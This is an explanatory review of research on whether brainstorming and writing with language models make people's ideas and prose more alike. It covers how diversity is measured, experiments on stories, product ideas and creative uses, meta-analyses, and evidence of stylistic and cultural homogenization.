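# Does brainstorming with AI narrow the range of options people consider?

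## What it means for a range of options to narrow, and how it is measured

Brainstorming means producing many ideas about a problem before judging any of them. Many people now brainstorm with a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, by asking it for product ideas, story openings or advice and working from the reply. Experiments often find that this improves each person's result but makes different people's results more alike. Whether the range of options has narrowed therefore depends on whose options one counts and how one decides that two options are the same.

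A language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict which word is likely to come next. It writes one word at a time, as *The paradox of creativity in generative AI* describes for the model GPT-4o. At each step, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and a setting called sampling temperature controls how it chooses among them. At a low temperature, it nearly always picks the most likely word. At a higher temperature, it picks unlikely words more often, so the same prompt (the text a user types in) can produce different replies.

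Training on raw text alone does not make a model a useful assistant, so developers add a second phase, post-training, to teach it to follow instructions and give answers that raters prefer. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) describes the two usual steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's preferences between answers and train the model to give answers more like the preferred ones.

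Variety matters in brainstorming because a team keeps its best idea and discards the rest. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, compare the search for a new product to prospecting for gold. Each idea is a place on a map, and its value is the amount of gold there. If the map has many separate rich spots, improving a first guess step by step leads only to the nearest one. A team therefore benefits from starting in places that are far apart, since a hundred good ideas that are nearly the same amount to little more than one attempt.

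### One person's options and everyone's options

Individual range is the set of distinct options one person considers. Collective diversity is how much ideas or texts differ between people in a group, and homogenization is a fall in collective diversity. Individual range can grow even when collective diversity falls.

Suppose four people want to raise money for a school library. Working alone, each lists three ways to do it, and no two lists overlap, so the group has 12 options. If they each ask a language model first, and all get the same four suggestions and then add a different idea of their own, each person's range grows from three options to five, but the group's shrinks from 12 to eight. No one can see that loss from their own list alone.

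An experiment therefore has to measure both quantities. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) scored the diversity of each participant's own ideas, then simulated a group by drawing ideas at random from different participants. Deng and colleagues compared only participants' first ideas to see how far apart people started, then tracked how many new categories each participant reached over ten ideas.

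### Embeddings and the average over pairs

Real participants rarely phrase the same option in the same words, so counting matches by eye quickly becomes hard. Most researchers instead use a separate model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of language models on marketing ideas, used 1,024 numbers per response.

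One can picture each list as an arrow from a common starting point. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, and their lengths play no part in it:

s = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

Arrows that point the same way score 1, arrows at a right angle score 0, and opposite arrows score −1. Meincke and colleagues give two pairs of student products as examples. A self-heating coffee mug and a desk lamp for studying have a similarity of 0.36, and two travel kits for mending clothes have a similarity of 0.82.

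The usual score for collective diversity is the average dissimilarity of all pairs. With n texts, and sᵢⱼ as the similarity of texts i and j, it is

D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ (1 − sᵢⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j.

Suppose three colleagues each propose a way to get office workers moving: a lunchtime walking group, a midday stroll with workmates, and a desk that rises every hour. In this invented example, the two walks have a similarity of 0.9, and the desk has a similarity of 0.3 to each walk. Subtracting each similarity from 1 gives dissimilarities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. Their average, the group's collective diversity, is 0.5. If the third colleague proposes a step-counting contest instead of the desk, with a similarity of 0.6 to each walk, the dissimilarities become 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. Collective diversity falls to 0.3, although the group still has three proposals.

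Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) use this kind of average in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* to follow a population as more of its members adopt a model. They point out that if similarity is 1 for identical items and 0 for all others, the average is the chance that two items drawn at random differ. In the library example, two options drawn from different people always differ without AI. With AI, they match with probability 4 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 16%, so the score drops from 1 to 0.84. The pool has lost a third of its options, which shows that an average over pairs can fall only a little even when many options disappear.

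Tests also show this weakness. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether 21 embedding-based measures respond to how many categories a collection holds (variety), how evenly items fall among them (balance), and how different the categories are (disparity). They built series of collections, each with 10,000 items, in which only one property changed, for instance from 10 topics up to 50, and checked whether each measure put the collections in the right order. Several measures did better on all three properties than the average over pairs, which is the measure researchers use most. Graph Entropy, which summarizes a network built from the embeddings, did best overall. So a study that finds no change in the average over pairs has only weak evidence that nothing narrowed.

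A measure's name doesn't reliably show how it is calculated. Su and colleagues found that "Remote-Clique" means the sum of all pairwise distances in one paper and their mean in another.

### Centres, counts and raters

A method that needs less computation compares each text with the centre of its group. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) computed the cosine similarity between each short story and the average embedding of all the other stories written under the same condition, then multiplied it by 100. A higher score means a story is closer to that average. Like the average over pairs, this score can mislead when the stories form two tight clusters, because each story is far from the centre even though the group has only two ideas.

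Counting unique ideas gets closer to what most people mean by a range of options. Meincke and colleagues treated two ideas as the same if their similarity reached 0.8. They then estimated how many distinct ideas a prompt could ever yield from how often ideas repeated.

The result depends heavily on the cut-off, and a cut-off that works with one embedding model may fail with another. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues that reported strong convergence among language models, also using a cut-off of 0.8. That is far above the median similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which is about 0.11. But answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed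 0.8. The pairs in the original paper exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs, so some convergence remained under the stricter comparison. For the students' product ideas in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, which Meincke and colleagues scored with another embedding model, the average similarity was only about 0.24.

Deng and colleagues used categories rather than cut-offs. They had a language model sort every fitness product idea by industry context (9 categories), psychological need (9) and product form (10), and counted how many of the 810 possible combinations a group covered. A portable dumbbell set for travellers, for example, falls under strength, convenience and traditional equipment. Such counts are easy to interpret, but they depend on the judgement of whoever drew up the categories. Other studies report the share of ideas that overlap with someone else's.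 The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that 94% of ChatGPT users' ideas for a toy made with a brick and a fan shared concepts.

People can also judge overlap directly. In *Directed Diversity* (2021), a study of brainstorming by online crowds, participants read two messages at a time and rated how different they were. Human ratings are the natural check on the measures above, but Meincke and colleagues note that they are subjective, that sentence structure and length can bias them, and that they are impractical for large pools of ideas. A pool of 100 ideas, for example, has 4,950 pairs to compare.

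### Effect sizes

These scores come in different units, so raw differences are hard to interpret. Doshi and Hauser found that access to one AI-generated idea raised a story's similarity to its group by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale. The scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so the increase was about 11% of that range.

The standardized effect size d puts such differences on a common scale. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average. If diversity averages 0.50 without AI and 0.42 with it, and the standard deviation is 0.10, then d = (0.42 − 0.50) / 0.10 = −0.8. By convention, researchers call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If a study measures similarity instead of diversity, narrowing gives a positive d.

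*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, pooled the few experiments that had compared the diversity of ideas from people with and without AI. It reported a Hedges' g (d with a slight correction for small samples) of −0.863, meaning that ideas were less diverse with AI. If the diversity scores follow a bell curve with equal spread in both groups, about 81% of the unaided scores lie above the average score with AI. But the estimate rests on only six observations from 1,017 participants, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.328 to −0.398, or from a very large loss of diversity to a fairly modest one.

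Dividing a difference in diversity scores by the standard deviation removes the units but keeps any bias in the underlying measure. Deng and colleagues compared people to a language model using both embedding-based and category-based measures. People were more diverse on both kinds, but the standardized gap was roughly two to three times as large with an embedding-based measure of collective diversity as with the category-based measures.

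### Wording, form and idea

That difference arises because people word the same idea in many ways, while a model tends to describe different ideas in similar words. Embeddings therefore overstate the variety of people's ideas and understate the variety of the model's. In the study by Deng and colleagues, two participants proposed nearly the same thing, eating more fruit and vegetables daily and eating plenty of fruit every day, but the embeddings gave their ideas a similarity of only 0.37. Two of the model's ideas, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions featured sensors, tracking and a companion app.

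Two ideas can be alike at one level and different at another, even when their wording is ignored. *StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with ideas for washing clothes with less water. One idea uses pressurized carbon dioxide and another uses near-critical water, but experts judge them similar because both clean with a pressurized fluid. Two other ideas both use microbubbles, but their mechanisms differ: one floats dirt away and the other shakes it loose with ultrasound. The paper's measure splits each idea into purpose, mechanism and implementation, and gives the core mechanism more weight. When tested against the judgements of 12 experts, it improved on the best embedding baseline by 31%.

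*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of content with form. The researchers scored pairs of model answers on 25 metrics covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. To see which of these matter to readers, they had eight annotators rate 90 pairs, with three annotators per pair, first for overall similarity and a day later for meaning and form separately. Meaning contributed most to the ratings of overall similarity, but form also contributed independently. Similarity scores from whole-answer embeddings correlated only moderately with the ratings of meaning (a rank correlation of 0.417, where 1 is perfect agreement) and had no significant relation to the ratings of form. When the researchers used the same embedding model to match answers sentence by sentence, the correlation with meaning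 was 0.606, so the weaker result for whole answers is probably due in part to reducing each answer to a single list of numbers.

Two answers can have a high embedding similarity and still disagree. For example, two answers to a question about linear graphs in mathematics have a similarity of 0.852, but they give incompatible definitions, and one contradicts its own example. The annotators gave the pair 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 for form.

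Qiu and colleagues then collected answers from 18 models to 279 open-ended prompts, at least 30 per model and prompt. For each metric they computed

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within),

where D_between is the average distance between answers from different models, D_within is the distance between answers from one model, and D_random is the distance between answers picked at random across all prompts and models. A value of 1 means that two models differ no more than one model differs from itself. A value of 0 means that they differ as much as random pairs do. For embeddings the result is (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.905, the highest of all 25 metrics. The researchers also tracked five families of models from 2024 to 2026.

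| What Qiu and colleagues compared | N across 18 models | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.905 | −10.0% |
| Best-matching sentences | 0.805 | +9.6% |
| Use of lists | 0.700 | −39.8% |
| Length | 0.433 | +31.5% |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.341 | +1.2% |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.332 | +78.0% |
| Stock closing phrases | 0.101 | +169.0% |

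The models give similar content in different words. They also grew more alike over the two years when judged by embeddings alone, but most of the other metrics that changed significantly moved the opposite way, with distances between models rising on 14 of 21. Each model's own responses became more repetitive, with distances falling on 17 of 22. People who all consult the same model are exposed to this second trend. Switching some of them to another model would vary the phrasing more than the substance. The study is limited by its use of English prompts and mostly small models. Model sizes also changed between years, so the trends have no single clear cause.

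Post-training also affects content and form differently. Qiu and colleagues followed two training pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The embedding distance between the resulting models fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.164 at the end, while their use of headers and stock openings grew more different.

The result of a brainstorming experiment can depend on whether researchers score the ideas or the wording. When a person brings an unusual idea and a model only improves its expression (AI refinement), the wording may move closer to the model's usual style while the idea stays the same. When the model supplies the idea and the person writes it up (AI ideation), the texts may look varied although everyone has proposed the same thing. A single embedding score could fall by the same amount in both cases. The software tool *emb-diversity* (2026) lets researchers score the same texts separately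 for meaning and style, which separates the two at least roughly.

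## What the brainstorming experiments found

Three experiments, on short stories, everyday inventions and new uses for household objects, compared the work of people who had access to ideas from a language model with the work of people who didn't. Two suggest that AI made the work less diverse collectively, and the third suggests that it made the work more diverse. All three used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are several generations behind the models available in late 2026. Because participants submitted only one story or idea per task, the experiments can measure how good each piece was and how much the work varied between people, but not how many options each person considered.

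### Short stories

Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story for readers aged about 15 to 24. They recruited the participants through Prolific, and most were not professional writers. They randomly assigned each writer a topic (an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet) and a level of help. Ninety-five writers got no help, 100 could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and 98 could request up to five. Every request used the same one-line prompt, which asked for a story summary on the writer's topic. Writers could not change the prompt, reply to the model or paste its idea into their story.

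Pressing the button was optional, and 88.4% of the writers who had it pressed it at least once. Those who could ask for up to five ideas asked for 2.55 on average. Doshi and Hauser kept writers who never pressed the button in their groups when comparing results. Excluding them would have mixed the effect of the ideas with any existing differences between people who want help and people who don't.

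A second group of 600 people then rated the stories on nine-point scales, without yet knowing that some writers had used AI. The novelty score was the average of three ratings (novel, original and rare). The usefulness score was the average of three others: how well the story suited its audience, how feasible it would be to turn it into a book, and how likely a publisher would be to do so.

| Change compared with writers who had no AI | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
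|---|---|---|
| Rated novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Rated usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |
| Rise in similarity as a share of the unaided range | 10.7% | 8.9% |

Similarity scores for short adventure stories fall within a small part of the 100-point scale. Even unaided stories had an average similarity of 82.85 to a GPT-4 idea on the same topic that their writers had never seen. Comparing the rise with the range of the unaided scores allows for this, but that range depends entirely on the two most extreme stories. Another way to judge the rise is to estimate a standardized effect from the p-value and the group sizes. For the group with up to five ideas, the p-value was 0.003, meaning that a difference this large would arise about three times in 1,000 if AI had no effect. This gives a standardized effect of roughly d = 0.4,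 between small and medium.

Giving writers access to more GPT-4 ideas did little to make their stories less similar to each other. Stories by writers with access to up to five ideas scored 5.1% higher on usefulness than stories by writers with access to one, but most of the rise in similarity remained. In both AI groups, stories were about 5% more similar to a GPT-4 idea than unaided stories were, so writers had stayed fairly close to the ideas they were given. The five ideas may also have been similar to each other, since they were replies to an identical request.

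The gains in quality went mainly to writers who scored low on a short creativity test. The test, taken before the writing began, asks for ten words as different in meaning as possible. Among low scorers, access to up to five AI ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%, which brought their stories level with those of high scorers, who gained almost nothing. Writers with AI ideas did not rate their own stories higher than unaided writers did. But Doshi and Hauser warn that anyone who learns what readers prefer will have a reason to use AI more, even as stories grow more alike.

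### Toys, gifts and dining tables

Lee and Chung (2024) set more practical tasks. Participants chose a gift for a teenager, invented a toy, found new uses for unwanted items or designed a dining table, according to Scimex's *Struggling with a creative task?*. Some used ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, some searched Google, and some had no help. *Generative AI and Creativity* reports a total of 1,701 participants. According to the University of Houston's *New UH/Rice Study Says ChatGPT Could Help People with Creativity*, raters from the same population as the participants and experts with more than five years of business experience judged the ideas without knowing where they came from. Both groups rated the ChatGPT ideas as more creative.

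Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reproduced that result by rerunning the original code on the original data, in a report issued by the Institute for Replication, *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*. The effects on rated creativity were between d = 0.32 and d = 1.88. They found two minor coding errors and a typing error, none of which changed a conclusion.

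Prochazka and colleagues also looked for signs that people improved on ChatGPT's ideas. In one experiment, they used response time as a rough measure of effort and found no significant correlation with creativity among ChatGPT users (−0.079). Lee and Chung had already found that ChatGPT's ideas scored about equally well whether or not people modified them. A participant who wanted a high rating therefore had little reason to change the model's reply. If many people submit nearly unchanged replies from the same model, some overlap is likely.

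Ratings of single ideas cannot reveal that overlap. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch looked for it in Lee and Chung's data. It was clearest in the ideas for a toy made from a fan and a brick, where almost all the ChatGPT users' ideas shared concepts and every unaided idea was unique. The Mack Institute reports that nine ChatGPT users, working separately, gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Consulting an outside source does not seem to be enough to cause this overlap, since people who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most unique concepts, according to Axios in *Study: ChatGPT's creativity gap* (2025).

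Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch then used embeddings to compare the pools of ideas from five experiments. In 37 of 45 comparisons, ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse than those of people who used another method. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, reports that the pattern held with other measures of similarity. The loss was consistent, but the 45 comparisons are not independent tests because they reuse ideas from the same five experiments. The count of significant results also does not measure how large the losses were.

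One of the five experiments showed no clear drop in diversity. The researchers suggest that its task left so little room for variety that ChatGPT could not narrow the answers much further. This is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that varies how much freedom people have within the same task.

The loss of diversity reflects both the model's tendencies and people's habits in using it. Doshi and Hauser had fixed the request to the model, but Lee and Chung's participants wrote their own prompts to ChatGPT, which were often similar. A better model might reduce the model's contribution. Axios reports that the researchers also tried GPT-4 and found its ideas more diverse than GPT-3.5's, though still much less diverse than people's.

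### AI ideas among other people's ideas

In one experiment, people saw AI ideas but did not work with a model, and the result was the opposite. For *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) recruited 844 volunteers from 48 countries and asked them for creative uses for a tire, a pair of pants, a shoe, a table and a bottle. For each object, participants ranked some example ideas by creativity, then submitted one idea of their own.

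The conditions differed in the examples participants saw. In the control condition, they saw six ideas from other people. In the others, they saw a mix of human ideas and ideas from ChatGPT, again running on GPT-3.5. The mix included either a few AI ideas (low exposure) or many (high exposure), and the AI ideas were either labeled as AI or not.

The human examples were always the latest ideas from people in the same condition, so each person's idea became an example for later participants. After 20 people, the researchers started a new chain with fresh examples. This let them watch ideas develop as they might in a group where people read each other's ideas. They collected 3,414 ideas across 175 planned chains.

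High exposure increased collective diversity, which Ashkinaze and colleagues measured as the median distance between pairs of ideas. The effect, expressed as Cliff's delta (which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no difference), was 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without. A delta of 0.31 means that a diversity score from the high-exposure condition is higher than one from the control condition about two times in three. Low exposure had a much smaller effect without labels (0.11) and no detectable effect with them. Ideas were no more original at either level of exposure, according to an automated scorer whose results correlate strongly with human ratings (0.81).

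The trend along the chains helps explain the increase. In the control condition, the distance between ideas fell by 0.39 points at each step (on a scale multiplied by 100), or about seven points over a whole chain. With high exposure, the slope was 0.53 to 0.57 points higher, which made it almost flat. So people's ideas gradually converged when they saw only one another's, and high exposure to AI ideas mostly prevented this.

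The choice of control group therefore matters. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers started from a blank page, while the other writers had a common source in GPT-4. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, the control participants already had a common source because they saw one another's ideas. Suppose a design team pins its sketches to a shared wall. New sketches will tend to resemble those already there, and a few from outside may break the pattern. If the designers had been working alone, sending them all the same outside sketches would be more likely to make their work alike.

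Participants also encountered the model differently. They read short AI ideas alongside human ones and then came up with their own, without writing prompts, asking for a better version or receiving a finished answer to hand in. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this passive exposure, and they accept that actively working with a model may reduce diversity even if merely seeing its ideas increases it. Lee and Chung's participants, by contrast, could submit what ChatGPT wrote.

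The volunteers may have been unusually motivated to be original, because about 41% came through a newsletter for creative professionals and everyone received feedback on how unusual their idea was. This applied to all conditions, so it cannot explain the difference between conditions, but less motivated people might have copied more of what they saw.

People who considered themselves less creative came up with ideas closer to the AI examples when they saw many of them instead of a few, but this effect was weaker when the examples were labeled. Labels made no such difference for people who considered themselves highly creative. Participants also tended to stay closer to labeled AI ideas for the harder objects, although five objects are too few to establish a pattern.

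### Two estimates of the average effect

Two meta-analyses have tried to estimate the overall loss of diversity. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. In a conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), the average rise in similarity was d = 0.334. Assuming diversity scores follow a bell curve, as for the 81% figure from *Generative AI and Creativity*, about 63% of scores without AI lie above the average with AI. If AI had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

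| | *Generative AI and Creativity* | De Rooij and Biskjaer |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of diversity | 4 | 19 |
| Effect sizes | 6 | 61 |
| End of the period covered | May 2025 | Early 2026 |
| Loss of diversity, in standard deviations | 0.863 | 0.334 |
| Role of publication bias | Too few studies to test | Does not explain the effect |

The larger estimate comes from only four studies, so it depends heavily on each of them. Removing one outlier from the six results shrinks the loss from 0.863 to 0.656, which closes about two-fifths of the gap between the two meta-analyses. Each of the six results also made up 16% to 17% of the weight in the average, so a study with 59 participants counted about as much as a result from one with several hundred.

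That small study may not belong in the pool. It compared short stories by people with stories by 60 language models, and the meta-analysis does not include the study among those of collaboration in its analysis of creativity. People and models are likely to differ more than people with and without a model's help, because people who use a model can still add their own ideas.

Doshi and Hauser's experiment supplied two of the six results, presumably from its two AI groups. Those groups share a control group, so if the stories written without AI happened to be unusually varied, both results would be too large. De Rooij and Biskjaer used a three-level statistical model, which allows for similarity between results from the same study.

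The tasks also differed. *Generative AI and Creativity* drew its diversity results from short stories, research proposals and business concepts. It included the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues when comparing the originality of people and AI, but not when estimating diversity, so the average of −0.863 excludes the clearest result in the other direction.

De Rooij and Biskjaer covered a wider range of tasks. In *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, Dolan (2026) describes four groups: divergent thinking, idea generation, writing and visual art. Divergent thinking tasks are very open, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. Idea generation tasks involve a more specific problem, such as how to improve public transport. Diversity fell most in idea generation, and there was no strong evidence of differences among the other three groups.

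A stronger effect in constrained tasks seems to conflict with Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch's explanation for their one exception, that a task can be too constrained to show a drop. Both could be right if the effect is greatest in moderately constrained tasks. A request for ways to improve public transport has many good answers, but a model may keep suggesting the same few. A task with only a handful of possible answers leaves no room for that narrowing, and a completely open one may give people more scope to pursue their own ideas. The pooled studies cannot settle this, because studies of different tasks may also differ in their participants, models and measures.

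The average for idea generation is the most relevant to brainstorming, so d = 0.334 probably understates the effect on brainstorming. But it may overstate the effect on the ideas themselves, rather than their wording, because many of the pooled studies used embeddings. Deng and colleagues showed that embeddings exaggerate the difference between people's ideas and a model's. Pooling more studies with this bias makes the average more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

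Publication bias is also a concern, because an average of published results will be too large if researchers publish striking results more readily than null ones. De Rooij and Biskjaer found that this did not explain their result. The larger estimate pools fewer than the ten studies that the usual tests need, so it is unclear whether publication bias inflated it. The tests are also less reliable when the true effect varies between studies, and about 94% of the variation in that pool reflected real differences between studies rather than chance.

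The benefit to individuals is no more certain. *Generative AI and Creativity* found that working with AI improved creativity by an average of 0.273 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.528). Laypeople gained 0.654, but people with an academic or business background showed no measurable gain. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* pooled 44 studies and found a larger average gain of 0.54, again mostly for non-experts, but also signs of possible publication bias. A company whose staff are already expert at a task might therefore lose some diversity of ideas without getting much better ones.

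### Older models and short exchanges

De Rooij and Biskjaer also looked at studies outside the laboratory that compared essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. Dolan reports that these studies showed a small but significant loss of diversity, with tentative signs of an effect after people stopped using AI. Few studies covered either question, and things other than AI may have changed between the earlier and later works.

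How far these numbers apply to current models is uncertain. Across all of *Generative AI and Creativity*, 62 of the 127 results came from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Even a more recent study of product ideas, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. It tested ways of making the model's ideas more varied, and several helped, but people working without AI still had the most diverse ideas. More capable models do not necessarily produce more varied ideas, since the newer models that Qiu and colleagues tested repeated themselves more.

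Many experiments also allowed only a brief exchange with the model. Doshi and Hauser's writers could press a button, but they could not ask for something stranger, reject a cliché or explain what they wanted. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) argues that such restrictions may exaggerate homogenization, because people cannot steer the model as they normally would. Participants with no reward for good work may also accept the first suggestion to finish quickly. To address both problems, the paper's first experiment had 200 people write longer stories (250 to 350 words), either alone or with free use of GPT-5 mini. Half the participants could earn a reward for quality and the other half for originality.

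A longer exchange can also give the model more chances to influence the result. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people wrote down an initial idea and then refined it with a model. Their ideas became less diverse when the model led the exchange, and also when the person led but the model offered suggestions. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) also found that the effect depended on the model's role. In its experiment on writing metaphors, collective diversity fell when AI was used to generate ideas but not when it was used to refine people's own.

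## What writing with AI does to style, meaning and cultural detail

Many people use a language model only after they have an idea, to finish a sentence, tidy a paragraph or turn notes into an essay. In the metaphor experiment, people who used AI this way maintained their collective diversity. But a text contains more than its main idea. Two people who support the same policy can differ in their phrasing, the examples they draw from their own lives and how firmly they state their position. A model's help can make writers more alike in any of these respects, and the evidence is strongest for phrasing.

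### Phrasing

In an early experiment, *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He tested whether the type of model matters. They hired 38 experienced writers to write argumentative essays of about 300 words on questions such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote three essays on different topics: one alone, one with GPT-3, which was trained only on raw text, and one with InstructGPT, which had also gone through post-training. When working with a model, writers could press the tab key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them. Each model contributed about a third of the text in the essays written with it.

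Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than solo essays, but those written with GPT-3 were not. In the solo essays, 0.9% of five-word phrases repeated one already in the collection, compared with 1.2% in the GPT-3 essays and 2.3% in the InstructGPT essays. "Keep up with the news" appeared six times in the solo essays and 14 times in the InstructGPT ones. The phrases that writers typed themselves were as varied as those in solo essays, so the repetition came from the third of the text that the model wrote. InstructGPT's suggestions were also more alike than GPT-3's.

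In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025, published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT. These models are now several generations old. The researchers scored each text for the complexity of its writing and compared the variance of the scores (the average squared distance from the mean) before and after rewriting.

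Sourati and colleagues report that variance fell by 21% to 50% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, request and type of text in their main results. Variance is based on squared distances from the average, so the typical distance shrank less, by about 11% to 29%. In the remaining combination, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar and syntax of abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111. Complexity is only one aspect of style, and two equally complex texts can sound very different.

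Style carries information about the writer, and AI rewriting removed some of it. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict writers' age, personality or politics from their texts. The classifiers' F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, fell by about 0.06 on average after rewriting. For age group, the score dropped from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected from random guessing. But the classifiers had learned from unedited texts, so some of the drop may reflect an unfamiliar style rather than missing information.

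The paper describes some links between words and traits as lost even though they changed very little. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055 and was no longer statistically significant. The difference between men's and women's use of negative emotion words shrank much more, from d = 0.25 to 0.09.

After rewriting, the classifiers more often mistook Republicans for Democrats and younger writers for older ones. This is a common shift, in which everyone moves in the same direction without necessarily becoming more alike.

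### Published texts before and after ChatGPT

Sourati and colleagues tested whether styles had also converged outside the laboratory. They tracked the monthly variance of writing complexity from January 2018 in 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles from the site Patch, and 80,238 abstracts from two fields of computer science. In all three collections, the trend in variance turned more steeply downward after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The variance of the abstracts was already falling before the release, and it fell nearly three times as fast afterward.

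A before-and-after comparison cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change, because other things changed at the same time. The abstracts came from research on language and computer vision, where work on large models grew quickly in those years. They might have become more similar because more papers covered similar subjects. The writers also changed as people joined and left each field or site. Even if ChatGPT was the cause, the totals cannot show whether its users' writing converged or other people began to imitate its style.

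Sourati and colleagues looked for evidence of causation by estimating the share of each month's texts that came from AI. They then tested whether this share helped to predict later variance better than past variance alone. It did for Reddit and the abstracts, but not for Patch. A third factor could still drive both AI use and variance, and the Reddit test estimates about 40 coefficients from little more than 60 months of data. The detector, Binoculars, flags text as AI-written when a language model can easily predict its words. If people began to write more conventionally for another reason, the estimated AI share could rise just as variance fell.

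Patch was the only source where variance dropped immediately when ChatGPT came out. People adopt a new tool gradually, so a sudden drop with no link to the AI share may mean that something else changed at the site. Sourati and colleagues suggest instead that editorial standards weakened the effect of AI on news writing.

Other studies of scientific abstracts have mixed results. *Bridging Language Barriers* (2025) analyzed more than a million abstracts, classifying authors as native or non-native English speakers by the origins of their names. After ChatGPT's release, the two groups became more similar in how varied their vocabulary was. Comparing the groups removes any change that affects both equally, although a name is an imperfect guide to someone's first language. Raccuglia's thesis at the University of Padua examined more than 60,000 abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and found no significant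 homogenization in vocabulary or overall meaning, though styles had changed. Both findings can be true, because the averages of two groups can move closer while the people within each group stay as varied as before.

This kind of convergence can be welcome. For example, a researcher whose English puts reviewers off loses little by sounding more like a native speaker. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) accept that a standard language can reduce bias against non-standard dialects, but think the risks remain substantial.

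*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) combines a comparison over time with a rewriting experiment, which uses AI-improved versions of 3,000 extracts from papers written before ChatGPT. The author and subject of each extract stay the same, so any difference comes from the model, which a comparison over time can't ensure. But the experiment leaves out the writers, who might reject some of the changes. Together, the two methods make it likely that AI has narrowed some published writing, but they don't show by how much.

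### Cultural detail

Writing with AI can also make people's writing more alike in what it describes and which details it includes. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) compared 60 people in India with 58 in the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English: three about their favorite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed and could press a key to accept them.

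The average embedding similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, a standardized effect of 0.44. Texts also became more alike within each country, with effects of 0.26 in India and 0.33 in the United States. To see which group's writing had changed more, Agarwal and colleagues compared people using AI in one country with unaided writers in the other. AI brought Indians closer to unaided Americans (0.22) more than it brought Americans closer to unaided Indians (0.12). Both effects are small. The significance tests also count every pair of texts as independent, although each text appears in many pairs, so the results are less certain than the p-values suggest.

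A classifier trained to identify a writer's country was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote without AI and 83.5% when they wrote with it. For the emails, which did not ask about food, festivals or famous people, its accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing India would have been right for 55% of the people who wrote with AI. Better grammar does not seem to explain the change, because the AI's suggestions did not significantly reduce Indian writers' errors.

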